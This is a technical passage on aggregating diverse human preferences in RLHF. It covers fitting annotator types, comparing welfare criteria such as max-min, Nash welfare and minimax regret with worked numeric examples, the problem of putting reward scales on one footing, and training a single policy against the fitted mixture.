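A small type may also consist of annotators who were not paying attention. Someone who clicks at random is equally likely to choose either response, so a type with a flat reward function fits them better than any real preference does. Others may always click the response on the left. The developer can look for fitted probabilities near 50%, choices that follow screen position, and failures on comparisons where one response is plainly nonsense. These checks are worth doing before the welfare step, because no policy can raise the expected reward of a type whose reward is flat.

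The developer can add a type whose reward is fixed at zero to capture careless annotators, and leave it out of the welfare rule. This type may also capture a minority whose tastes the shared features cannot represent, because the model cannot predict their choices either. Before discarding the type, the developer should train a separate reward model on its members' comparisons. If that model predicts their held-out choices better than chance, at least some of them have real preferences.

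### Recovering simulated types

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on 60 simulated users, half of whom preferred schoolchild-level answers and half PhD-level ones. Given $K=2$, the algorithm had sorted all 60 correctly after the fourth round. They report similar results for concise versus informative answers and for friendly versus unfriendly ones. This shows that the algorithm works in the easiest case, where the groups are equally large and their number is known.

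For GlobalOpinionQA, a harder dataset, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 training users from four countries. Each user answered 32 questions, with answer probabilities taken from their country's polls. The table compares a single DPO policy, their EM-DPO method, and separate policies trained using each user's known country.

| Country (share) | Margin: single | Margin: EM-DPO | Margin: known | Accuracy: single | Accuracy: EM-DPO | Accuracy: known |
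|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (15%) | 0.613 | 0.853 | 0.733 | 0.681 | 0.710 | 0.703 |
| Indonesia (20%) | 1.139 | 1.474 | 1.302 | 0.732 | 0.715 | 0.740 |
| Mexico (30%) | 1.187 | 1.558 | 1.233 | 0.754 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| Pakistan (35%) | 1.187 | 1.617 | 1.183 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.779 |

EM-DPO has larger reward margins than the single policy for all four countries, but it is less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Britain, the smallest group, gains the most accuracy, at 2.9 points. If the evaluation sets were as small as those assumed earlier for the personality data, the standard error would again be almost 3 points, and none of these differences would be reliable. Weighted by share, accuracy is 73.9% for the single policy, 74.2% for EM-DPO and 74.8% with known countries, so even knowing the countries adds only 0.9 points.

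EM-DPO's margins are even larger than those obtained with known countries. Chidambaram and colleagues take this as a sign that their method found structure within countries. A simpler explanation is that its policies are more confident without being right more often, perhaps because they were trained for five rounds. The margins of their one-round clustering baseline are close to those with known countries, which fits this explanation. Also, people in the same country have no lasting differences of opinion in the simulation, because each answer is a fresh draw from the national poll.

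Li and colleagues report much larger gains for MoPLEx. On UltraFeedback, where the "types" are four criteria for judging responses, it sorted 70.9% of rankings correctly. Three mixtures fitted to pairs, including MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO, sorted about 27% correctly, and guessing would score 25%. MoPLEx's average ranking accuracy was 75.0%, against 58.2% for a single DPO model, but on truthfulness it scored 70.5% and DPO scored 72.2%. The sorting test puts MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO at a disadvantage because it uses single rankings, and they are designed to combine all of one person's choices.

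On Persona, MoPLEx sorted 57.1% of comparisons into the correct one of 12 profiles, while the other mixtures got 18% to 20% right. The prompts or responses must have contained clues to the profile. Without such clues, a rule based on a single comparison can assign only one profile to each of the two possible outcomes, so it is right at most $2/12 \approx 17\%$ of the time if the profiles are equally common. A developer should not expect similar clues with real annotators.

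The same experiment shows that a badly fitted mixture can be less accurate than a single model. On Persona, the three pairwise mixtures had ranking accuracies of 49.6% to 53.2%, compared with 57.7% for a single DPO model. None of these recovery tests combined a large majority with a small minority, the case where choosing $K$ is hardest.

### Tests on real annotators

Direct tests of discrete types on real, identified annotators are scarce. In Park and colleagues' experiment with five prolific Reddit workers, described earlier, two clusters worked better than one shared reward model. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used data from 21 workers on the same summarization task. They learned an embedding (a list of numbers) for each worker, used the embeddings to divide the workers into two groups, and trained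 a reward model for each group. The group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a single model.

This is very weak evidence for types. All three models are only slightly more accurate than chance, and Shashidhar and colleagues give no error bars. They also don't report the single model's accuracy on each group, so the groups may simply differ in how predictable they are.

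The embeddings fail the stability check. With eight numbers per worker, the most similar pair that Shashidhar and colleagues list is workers 8 and 9, with a similarity of 0.80. With 16 numbers, it is workers 3 and 5, at 0.45. Among the 210 pairs of 21 workers, random vectors would produce about one pair above 0.80 with eight numbers and about seven above 0.45 with 16, so the reported similarities are no stronger than chance would produce.

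Most other work on real annotators gives each person an individual reward instead of a discrete type. Two common baselines are PAL and variational preference learning (VPL). PAL gives each user weights over a finite set of prototypes, according to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), while VPL encodes a user's past choices as a vector. PAL is closer to a mixture of types, since a type is a prototype that receives all of a user's weight. But the original version of PAL stores weights only for users in the training data (*Personalized RewardBench*, 2026), so testing it on new annotators requires an extension.

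*LoRe* (2025) tested PAL and VPL on PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and on Reddit summaries. Both did well on the Reddit data, with 20 users in training and 20 new ones, but were not competitive on PRISM, with 643 of each. VPL was also much less accurate for new users than for known ones, a sign of overfitting. *LoRe* attributes the poor results to the larger number of users, but the small number of answers per user could explain them equally well. New Reddit users supplied 50 examples each, while PRISM users averaged fewer than four.

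Four answers are too few to place someone in a type. In the earlier example, with choice probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a member of a 20% minority needed about 13 answers. A developer could use PRISM to estimate what types exist, but not to tell reliably who belongs to each. More answers help. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), PAL's score for new users on another dataset rose from 56% after five answers to 61% after 20, where guessing scores 50%.

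Comparisons with a single reward model also need care. *PerSPL* (2026) compares one with PAL and VPL on Reddit summaries and Chatbot Arena, among other datasets, and reports results for known and new users separately. But PAL and VPL use the small, older models OPT-350M and GPT-2, while the single model uses features from a newer reward model, so a difference in accuracy could come from the underlying language model. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of discrete types, but its mixture weights depend on the prompt, so better predictions could reflect preferences that vary by prompt rather than lasting groups of people.

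## Choosing a welfare criterion and putting the types' rewards on one scale

The first stage of the method ends with $K$ reward functions and their mixture weights. To train one policy from them, a developer needs a welfare criterion, which is a rule that ranks policies by what each type receives. Write

$$V_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]$$

for type $k$'s expected reward under policy $\pi$. Leaving the KL penalty aside for now, the main criteria are:

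- Expected utility: maximize $\sum_k \eta_k V_k(\pi)$.
- Max-min: maximize $\min_k V_k(\pi)$.
- Leximin: do the same, but break ties by the second-lowest $V_k$, then the third-lowest, and so on.
- Nash welfare: maximize $\prod_k \big(V_k(\pi) - z_k\big)$, where $z_k$ is a stated zero point for type $k$.
- Minimax regret: minimize $\max_k \big[V_k(\pi_k) - V_k(\pi)\big]$, where $\pi_k$ is the best policy for type $k$ alone.

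### Three responses and two types

Suppose a majority type makes up 90% of annotators and a minority type 10%. A prompt has three possible responses. Response A is worth 10 to the majority and 1 to the minority, B is worth 8 and 3, and C is worth 4 to both. If the policy must always give the same response, the criteria disagree:

| Quantity | A (10, 1) | B (8, 3) | C (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
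| Average reward, weighted by share | 9.1 | 7.5 | 4 | A |
| Lowest reward | 1 | 3 | 4 | C |
| Product of rewards, with both zero points at 0 | 10 | 24 | 16 | B |
| Largest regret | 3 | 2 | 6 | B |

Leximin also picks C, because there is no tie to break.

Expected utility weights each type by its share of annotators, while the other criteria include each type once. If the Nash welfare product ran over the ten annotators instead of the two types, nine of its factors would belong to the majority, and A would win. The number of fitted types can also change the winner. If EM split the majority into five identical types, the product would be $10^5 \times 1 = 100{,}000$ for A and $8^5 \times 3 = 98{,}304$ for B, so A would win although nobody's preferences had changed. Duplicate types don't affect max-min or minimax regret.

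Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, place the average, the product and the minimum in one family. For $M$ types with positive values $v_m$, which all count equally,

$$W_\alpha(v) = \Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the plain average, $\alpha \to 0$ gives the geometric mean, which produces the same ranking as the product, and $\alpha \to -\infty$ gives the minimum. In the example, A and B tie at $\alpha = 1$ because both average 5.5 when the two types count equally. B scores highest for $\alpha$ between about $-1.9$ and 1, and C scores highest below that. A developer can therefore choose how much priority to give the worst-off type, rather than having to rank policies by the minimum alone.

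### Arguments for and against each criterion

The best-known argument for the average comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. To get equal weights, he imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone. In the example, this observer has a 90% chance of belonging to the majority and expects 9.1 from A, more than from B or C. Aouad and colleagues cite this theorem to justify making average utility the target of their sign estimator.

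The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up utilities ignores the separateness of persons, since a gain to one person does not compensate another for a loss. Moving from B to A gives nine annotators in ten 2 more each and takes 2 from the tenth, which counts as an improvement because the average rises by 1.6. A utilitarian can reply that if we choose B, each of the nine loses as much as the tenth gains, and that if the minority's loss were more serious, a correct measure of utility would give it a larger value. The reply is reasonable, but it requires a measure that is comparable across people, and fitted rewards don't provide one.

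Rawls argued that people choosing their society's rules without knowing their own place in it, or the odds of each place, would guard against the worst one. Harsanyi answered in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that this gives absolute priority to the worst-off, however little they gain and however much others lose. In a move from B to C, one annotator in ten gains 1 and the other nine each lose 4. Rawls replied that his principle applies to a society's basic institutions, and he measured people's positions by rights, opportunities and income, not by how well their preferences were satisfied. This defense supports his principle better than it supports a max-min rule for chatbot responses. It carries over best to a system that people depend on and can't easily replace, such as a model that handles applications for public benefits.

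Max-min also ignores everyone except the worst-off. A fourth response worth 6 to the majority and 4 to the minority would rate equal to C under max-min, although it is better for nine people in ten and worse for nobody. Leximin, which the economist Amartya Sen proposed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off type. But fitted rewards almost never tie exactly. If estimation error made the fourth response worth 3.99 to the minority, leximin would pick C. Adding a small multiple of the average to the max-min objective handles near ties as well.

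Nash welfare comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which two parties either agree on an outcome or fall back on a known alternative. Nash showed that a few conditions single out the outcome with the largest product of gains over that alternative. One condition is that multiplying either party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, must not change the outcome. As a welfare criterion, the product weighs percentage changes in reward. Moving from A to B cuts the majority's reward by 20% and triples the minority's, so the product rises. Moving from B to C halves the majority's reward and raises the minority's by a third, so the product falls. Percentages are meaningless without a zero point, and a language model's users have no agreed alternative to supply one. The reference policy is the most natural candidate, because it is what everyone would get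 without preference training.

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) for a single decision-maker who does not know the state of the world. Chidambaram and colleagues replaced the states with types. The criterion is appealing because it compares each type's reward with the most that any policy could give that type. The minority can get at most 4, so giving it 3 leaves a regret of only 1, however low 3 looks next to the majority's 8. For the same reason, a type for which every available response is poor gets no extra consideration.

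Herman Chernoff objected in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* (1954) that regret depends on options nobody would choose. If we add a response worth 0 to the majority and 10 to the minority, the minority's best becomes 10 and its regret under B rises from 1 to 7. The largest regrets are then 9 for A, 7 for B, 6 for C and 10 for the new response, so the choice moves from B to C. A type that gives one response a very high reward thus pulls the policy toward its own preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues' definition limits this effect because they measure regret from the policy that is best for the type after the KL penalty. A response that the reference policy almost never produces has little effect on that benchmark unless its reward is very high.

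### What lotteries change

A policy is a probability distribution, so it can also mix the three responses. Mixing never raises expected utility above that of the best single response. Max-min still picks C here, because C is the minority's favorite and any mixture would give the minority less than 4. Nash welfare still picks B. The minimax regret choice does change, because giving A 25% of the time and B 75% leaves each type with a regret of 1.5, compared with a largest regret of 2 under B alone.

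Mixtures help max-min most when the types want opposite things. Suppose one response is worth 10 to the first type and 0 to the second, and another is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second. Always giving the same response leaves one type with 0, but choosing between them by coin toss gives each type 5 on average.

This depends on where the minimum stands in the formula. Park and colleagues combine the annotators' rewards for each response first and then average over responses:

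$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac1\alpha \log\Big(\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

This again ranges from the average at $\alpha = 0$ to the minimum as $\alpha \to -\infty$. At the minimum, both opposed responses and the coin toss score 0. Zhong and colleagues instead take the minimum of the expected rewards, which would give the coin toss a score of 5. However, their theory of reward-based policies covers only deterministic policies. A deterministic policy can still favor one type on some prompts and the other type on others.

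The two formulas express different ideas of fairness. The minimum of the expectations suits someone who asks a chatbot a thousand questions, because that person will receive roughly the expected reward. But someone who asks a single important question gets only one response, and if it is bad, it helps them little that the policy could have produced a better one. Park and colleagues' order of operations seems better for such uses.

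### Why the fitted rewards are not comparable

So far, the numbers 10, 8 and 4 for the majority have been on the same scale as 1, 3 and 4 for the minority. Preference data don't provide such a scale. Let $u_k$ be type $k$'s true reward in units that have the same meaning for everyone, and let $s_k$ measure how consistently the type's members act on it. Their choices follow

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(s_k\,[u_k(x,y_1) - u_k(x,y_2)]\big),$$

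so the fitted reward is

$$r_k(x,y) = s_k\,u_k(x,y) + c_k(x),$$

where $c_k(x)$ is an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A type that sees a difference of 1 and chooses carefully, with $s_k = 2$, picks the better response 88% of the time. So does a type that sees a difference of 2 and chooses less carefully, with $s_k = 1$. More comparisons cannot separate the two cases, and neither can repeated questions, because both types have the same choice probabilities. Annotators who are tired or who work in a second language may look as if they care less than they do.

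The effects on the example are large:

| Criterion | Original rewards | Add 5 to the minority's | Multiply the minority's by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A | A | B |
| Max-min | C | B | A |
| Nash welfare, zero points at 0 | B | B | B |
| Minimax regret | B | B | C |

The minority would make the same choices with the first two sets of rewards. It would choose more consistently with the third set, but its choices would be just as consistent if its true rewards were unchanged and its members were ten times as careful.

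Adding a constant to one type's rewards raises every response's average by the same amount and raises that type's best reward as much as its actual reward, so the policies chosen by expected utility and minimax regret do not change. The max-min policy does change, because the constant affects which type looks worst off. When the policy can mix responses, each point added to the minority's rewards moves 20 percentage points of probability from C to B, until the policy gives only B when the constant is 5. Larger constants move the policy toward A, and it always gives A once the constant reaches 9. In this example, any efficient policy can therefore be the max-min choice, depending on an arbitrary constant.

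Multiplying the minority's rewards by 10 makes max-min select A, the majority's favorite response, because the rewards for A become 10 and 10 and the minority no longer looks badly off. A developer might expect the opposite, since max-min is meant to protect the minority. The other two criteria whose choices change give the minority more, because they now count its losses as ten times larger. Nash welfare's choice stays the same because the factor of 10 multiplies every product equally. Its choice can still depend on the constant added to the rewards, and adding 8 to the minority's rewards instead of 5 moves it from B to A.

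Sen distinguished the criteria by the comparisons between people that they require. Max-min and leximin require knowing whether one person is better off than another (a comparison of levels). Expected utility and regret require knowing only whether one person gains more than another loses (a comparison of differences). Nash welfare requires neither, but each type must have a meaningful zero point.

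Park and colleagues note that their formula satisfies translation independence and that Zhong and colleagues' formula satisfies scale independence. Each property covers only changes that apply to all types at once, such as adding the same constant to every reward. But comparisons leave a separate constant and a separate multiplier undetermined for each type, and changing these can change how either family of formulas ranks policies. The exception is the product, at $\alpha = 0$, which gives the same ranking when each type's reward is multiplied by a different positive number.

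The lack of a common scale also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, annotators express their preferences between two answers as probabilities. A worst-off rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, then rescales the two so they sum to 100%. Everyone gives the first answer 20% except one person, whose true preference is 60%. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets 33%. If that person claims 87% instead, it gets 60%, as they wanted. Park and colleagues prove that charging annotators for their reports' effect on others removes this incentive, but a developer would need the power to impose the charges.

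### Remedies and what each one assumes

Every remedy chooses something that it treats as equal for all types.

| Remedy | Corrects constants | Corrects multipliers | What it treats as equal across types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each type's mean reward under a reference distribution | Yes | No | How well off they are on average under that distribution |
| Measure regret from each type's own best policy | Yes | No | How well off they are under their own best policy |
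| Stretch each type's rewards to run from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | How much the step from worst to best response matters |
| Give one outside option a reward of zero | Yes | No | How well off they are with that option |

To give results in common units, the remedies that leave the multipliers unchanged also require all types to choose equally consistently.

**Subtracting a reference mean.** If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, the majority's mean reward is 7.33 and the minority's is 2.67. Subtracting these means makes A worth 2.67 to the majority and −1.67 to the minority, B worth 0.67 and 0.33, and C worth −3.33 and 1.33. Among single responses, max-min now picks B. In general, it now favors the policy under which the type that gains least over the reference policy gains as much as possible.

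This works badly if the reference policy already favors the majority, because the minority's treatment is then judged against a poor starting position. Suppose the reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The mean rewards are then 9.2 for the majority and 1.5 for the minority, and max-min picks A if it has to pick a single response. If it can mix responses, it gives A 67.5% of the time and B otherwise, which improves both types' rewards by only 0.15.

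To compare types, a developer has to subtract each type's own mean reward before combining the types' rewards. Park and colleagues' algorithm for a single shared policy combines the annotators' rewards first, then subtracts the reference mean of the result. This helps with their confidence sets by removing arbitrary differences in level between candidate reward functions. But it doesn't put annotators on one scale, because it comes too late to change which of them looks worst off.

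**Regret from each type's own best policy.** Chidambaram and colleagues compute regret from policies, using $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as type $k$'s reward:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

Any constant for a prompt appears in both terms and cancels. They present minimax regret as fundamentally different from the max-min reward rule in MaxMin-RLHF, but with rewards of this form, the two are very close. The closed form for the best policy shows that $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $r_k - \beta\log Z_k$, and $\beta\log Z_k$ is the highest KL-penalized reward that type $k$ can reach. Every type's best possible score is therefore zero. With the KL penalty included, type $k$'s score under a shared policy is

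$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k),$$

which is exactly minus its alignment gap. A developer who fits types with DPO and then applies max-min to these scores is minimizing the largest alignment gap, whether or not that was the intention. Chidambaram and colleagues' own objective differs slightly, since it leaves the KL penalty out of the regret and adds it separately.

Rescaling each type's rewards to a fixed range, with its worst response at 0 and its best at 1, turns A into (1, 0), B into (0.67, 0.67) and C into (0, 1). This removes both the constant and the multiplier. With every type's best at 1, its regret is 1 minus its reward, so max-min and minimax regret always give the same result. Here B is best under both, while A is still best under expected utility.

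Stretching lets the worst response set the scale. If we add a response worth −20 to the majority and 1 to the minority, the majority's rewards for A, B and C become 1, 0.93 and 0.80. This makes the majority's loss from C look small, and the max-min choice changes from B to C. A language model can produce any number of terrible responses, so the developer has to limit the range to responses that the reference policy might plausibly give. Stretching also magnifies the preferences of a type that barely cares, including a false type made up of careless annotators.

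A different assumption is that everyone's rewards lie between the same upper and lower limits. Halpern and colleagues describe results for rewards between 0 and 1, but nobody's rewards have to fill that range. A nearly indifferent person can have rewards between 0.4 and 0.5, and will then have less influence on the average. This seems to describe people better, but it requires knowing where each person's rewards lie within the range, and comparisons lack that information.

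**A shared outside option.** Aouad and colleagues assume that one option has zero utility for everyone and that everyone's choices are equally noisy. For a chatbot, that option might be a refusal to answer. This assumption is convincing only if a refusal hurts all types about equally, which is unlikely when some can easily get help elsewhere.

A developer could give every annotator the same pair of anchor responses, one nonsensical and one adequate, and set their rewards to 0 and 1 for all types. This would fix the constant and the multiplier on that prompt, and it is less sensitive to strange responses than scaling by the range of rewards. But people choose the adequate response almost every time, so the gap between the two rewards is hard to estimate. The fitted gap is 4.6 for a type that chooses the adequate response 99% of the time and 6.9 for one that chooses it 99.9% of the time.

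None of these assumptions can be tested with comparisons alone. A developer can, however, compute the chosen policy under several of them. In the example, three of the remedies change max-min's choice from C to B, which suggests that C depended on taking the raw zero points literally. If the remedies had disagreed, the developer would have had to argue for one of them. Regret from each type's own best policy is probably the easiest to defend for a shared chatbot, because it requires no judgment about who is better off overall. Nash welfare with the reference policy as its zero point requires even less judgment, since its choice doesn't change when each type's rewards are shifted by a separate constant or scaled by a separate multiplier, but it builds in whatever advantage the reference policy gives the majority.

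### Which criteria comparisons can support

In their survey, Halpern and colleagues explain how the type of data limits the choice of criterion. As explained earlier, one anonymous comparison per person is not enough to reliably find the response with the highest average reward, but some methods achieve an average reward within a known factor of the highest. Distortion measures this shortfall. It is the highest achievable average reward divided by the chosen policy's average reward, in the worst case over all populations that fit the data. Here, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and everyone chooses with the same consistency $s$.

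When $s$ is large, every method that uses such data has a distortion of at least about $s/2$ for some population. Standard RLHF without a KL penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about $s$ and at most a constant times $s^2$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, achieves the optimal $s/2$. Its name refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare. Distortion grows with $s$ because people who choose more consistently reveal less about how strongly they feel. When nearly everyone picks their preferred response every time, a slight preference looks the same as an intense one.

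Criteria that favor the worst-off have no such fallback, because one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. Two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences under the linear models described earlier, and Halpern and colleagues conclude that a developer could then optimize any welfare function.

That conclusion holds only because the models' assumptions fix the scale of the rewards. A reward that is linear in features has no free constant, and Ge and colleagues also give every preference vector a length of one, which makes everyone's preferences equally strong by definition. With flexible reward models, even unlimited comparisons from every annotator would not determine the constants and multipliers. Max-min therefore needs a common scale as well as linked answers.

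### Guarantees when the types are known

Zhong and colleagues show that once the scale is settled, the choice of criterion has little effect on how fast a policy improves with more data. They study $M$ parties, which are types whose membership is recorded. Each party supplies $n$ comparisons. The method has three steps:

1. Fit all the parties' rewards together by maximum likelihood.
2. Build a confidence set around each party's reward.
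3. Choose the policy with the highest welfare when every party's reward takes the least favorable value in its set.

The third step keeps the policy away from responses whose value the data barely support. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out constants, the resulting policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

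The same formula holds for the average, for the minimum and for the geometric mean. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons under each of them. The guarantee has these conditions:

- Each comparison comes with its party's identity, and people answer honestly.
- Rewards are linear in $d$ known features, and the parties' weights on those features lie in a shared space of only $r$ dimensions.
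- The parties' preferences together cover all $r$ dimensions reasonably evenly, and the compared responses differ in every feature direction.
- The number of comparisons per party is much larger than $d$.
- The coverage coefficient $C^*$, which is large if the best policy relies on responses unlike those in the data, stays bounded.
- The policy is deterministic, and so is the best policy to which the bound compares it.

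Sharing a low-dimensional space reduces the main problem with having many features, because the term with $d$ shrinks as the number of parties grows. But $n$ must still exceed $d$. If a language model represents text with 4,096 numbers, every party, including the smallest, would have to supply well over 4,096 comparisons. If parties supply different numbers of comparisons, $n$ is the smallest of those numbers, so more data from the majority does not improve this term of the bound.

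Criteria with the same rate can also have different shortfalls, because $C^*$ depends on the best policy, which differs between criteria. If most responses in the data suit the majority, the data may cover the best policy for the average well but not the best policy for the minimum. The same amount of data could then leave a much larger shortfall under max-min.

The scale depends on a constant, $C_0$, which Zhong and colleagues add to every party's reward to keep all values positive. They acknowledge that it cancels out of every comparison but can change the chosen policy. A larger constant shrinks the percentage differences between parties, which brings Nash welfare closer to the plain average. Max-min is unaffected by $C_0$, since everyone gets the same amount, but it depends on the implicit assumption that a response whose features are all zero is worth the same to every party. Shifting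 the features by a fixed amount would leave every choice probability unchanged but would raise some parties' rewards and lower others', and could give a different max-min policy.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a simulation with 24 parties in three equal clusters and nine responses to each of three prompts. Half of the parties supplied $n$ comparisons each, with $n$ ranging from 150 to 3,000 across runs, and the other half supplied $2n$. The joint method had lower Nash welfare shortfalls than fitting each party separately. Pooling everyone into one reward model left a substantial shortfall that more data did not remove, even when each party had equal weight. The policies trained for Nash welfare also did better than the pooled ones on the average and the minimum. All the clusters were the same size, so the simulation doesn't show how a small minority would fare under each criterion.

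## Training one policy against the fitted mixture

Once a developer has $K$ fitted reward models on a common scale and a welfare criterion, they need to find the policy that the criterion ranks highest. Max-min makes this harder because any training update can change which type is worst off. Rewriting the problem as a game removes much of the difficulty and shows that the max-min policy is an ordinary RLHF policy trained on a particular weighted average of the types' rewards.

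### The game between the policy and the weights

With the KL penalty included, the max-min objective is

$$\max_\pi \Big[\min_k V_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

Give each type a weight $\lambda_k \ge 0$, with the weights summing to one. The average $\sum_k \lambda_k V_k(\pi)$ is lowest when all the weight is on the type with the lowest $V_k$, so the minimum over types equals the minimum over weights. The problem becomes $\max_\pi \min_\lambda J(\pi,\lambda)$, where

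$$J(\pi,\lambda) = \sum_k \lambda_k V_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This describes a game in which one player picks the policy to make $J$ high, and an opponent responds with the weights that make $J$ low. $J$ is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so by Sion's minimax theorem the value is the same if the opponent moves first. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use this swap to solve the game. Once the weights are fixed, the policy player faces a standard RLHF problem with the single reward $\sum_k \lambda_k r_k$, and the closed form from earlier gives the answer:

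$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\sum_k \lambda_k r_k(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}.$$

At this policy $J$ equals $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \log Z_\lambda(x)$. The opponent therefore chooses the weights that minimize

$$G(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac1\beta\sum_k \lambda_k r_k(x,y)\Big).$$

The weights that minimize $G$ are the least favorable weights, $\lambda^*$, and $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ is the max-min policy. Because $G$ is a convex function of only $K$ numbers, estimating it is harder than minimizing it.

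The slope of $G$ with respect to $\lambda_k$ is $V_k(\pi_\lambda)$, the expected reward that type $k$ gets from the policy trained with those weights. If one type gets more than another, moving weight from the first to the second lowers $G$. So at $\lambda^*$, all types with positive weight get the same expected reward, and any type that gets more has zero weight.

The types' shares $\eta_k$ don't appear in $G$, so they have no effect on $\lambda^*$ once the rewards are fitted. A small type still gets zero weight if a policy trained for the other types already serves it well.

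The swap requires that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. The policies a neural network can represent do not form a convex set, so for a real language model the result is an approximation, probably a good one for a large model.

### Two responses and two types

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy produces responses A and B with probability $1/2$ each. The A type assigns a reward of 2 to A and 0 to B, and the B type assigns 0 to A and 1 to B. If the policy produces A with probability $p$, the expected reward is $2p$ for the A type and $1-p$ for the B type. These are equal at $p = 1/3$.

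The weights that produce this policy follow from the log-odds of A over B, which are $2\lambda_A - \lambda_B$. Setting the log-odds to $\log(1/2) = -0.69$, with $\lambda_B = 1-\lambda_A$, gives $\lambda_A = 0.10$. Both weights are positive and both types get the same reward, so this is the solution.

| Weights on the A and B types | Probability of A | A type's reward | B type's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
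| 0.10 and 0.90 (max-min) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.69 | 0.15 |

If the A type makes up 90% of annotators, the last row is the expected-utility policy. Max-min then raises the B type's reward from 0.15 to 0.67, but the average over annotators falls from 1.54 to 0.67. The max-min row stays the same if the A type makes up only 10%. Its weights look like reversed population shares only by coincidence. The B type needs a large weight because its preference is weaker on this scale, so each unit of its weight moves the policy half as far as a unit of the A type's.

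### What β does to the worst-off type

Under max-min, lowering $\beta$ never reduces the worst-off type's fitted reward. A smaller penalty for leaving the reference policy lets the optimal policy move further from it, which it does only to raise the minimum reward. With fixed weights, lowering $\beta$ can reduce the worst-off type's reward. The table gives the B type's expected reward in the example, which is the lower of the two rewards in every cell except where max-min makes them equal.

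| $\beta$ | Max-min | Weights 0.50 and 0.50 | Weights 0.90 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.007 | less than 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

As $\beta$ grows, every column approaches 0.5, the B type's reward under the reference policy. The KL penalty therefore raises the B type's reward when the objective is a weighted average that favors A, but can only lower it under max-min. In this example, the max-min policy stays at $p = 1/3$ for every $\beta$ up to 1.44. Above that, all the weight is on the B type, and only the penalty keeps its reward down.

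A small $\beta$ makes the policy very sensitive to errors in the weights. At $\beta = 0.1$, the least favorable weight on the A type is 0.31. Using 0.36 instead raises the probability of A from 0.33 to 0.69 and cuts the B type's reward to 0.31. At $\beta = 1$, the same error of 0.05 raises the probability of A only to 0.37. The reward models are also less reliable far from the reference policy, so a higher fitted reward may not mean a higher real reward.

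### Worst on average or worst on each prompt

$V_k$ is an average over prompts, so the objective above protects the type that is worst off on average. A stricter objective finds the worst-off type separately for every prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_k \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_k(x,y)\Big] \;\le\; \min_k \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_k(x,y).$$

Under the stricter objective, each prompt has its own least favorable weights. Suppose half of all prompts are like the example, and the two types swap places in the other half. Max-min on average gives both types a weight of 0.5 by symmetry. Each type then gets 1.24 on half of the prompts and 0.38 on the other half, an average of 0.81. Max-min on each prompt gives both types 0.67 on every prompt. Each type's average is 0.14 lower, but neither type gets as little as 0.38 on any prompt.

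Averaging works well for types whose members ask about everything in similar proportions. It is harder to defend when some prompts matter far more than others, because good film reviews can make up for bad medical advice. The per-prompt version, however, requires the arbitrary constant in each type's reward to be right on every prompt, whereas averaging requires only the mean of those constants to be right. A workable compromise is to divide prompts into a few topics and treat each combination of type and topic as a separate type in the game.

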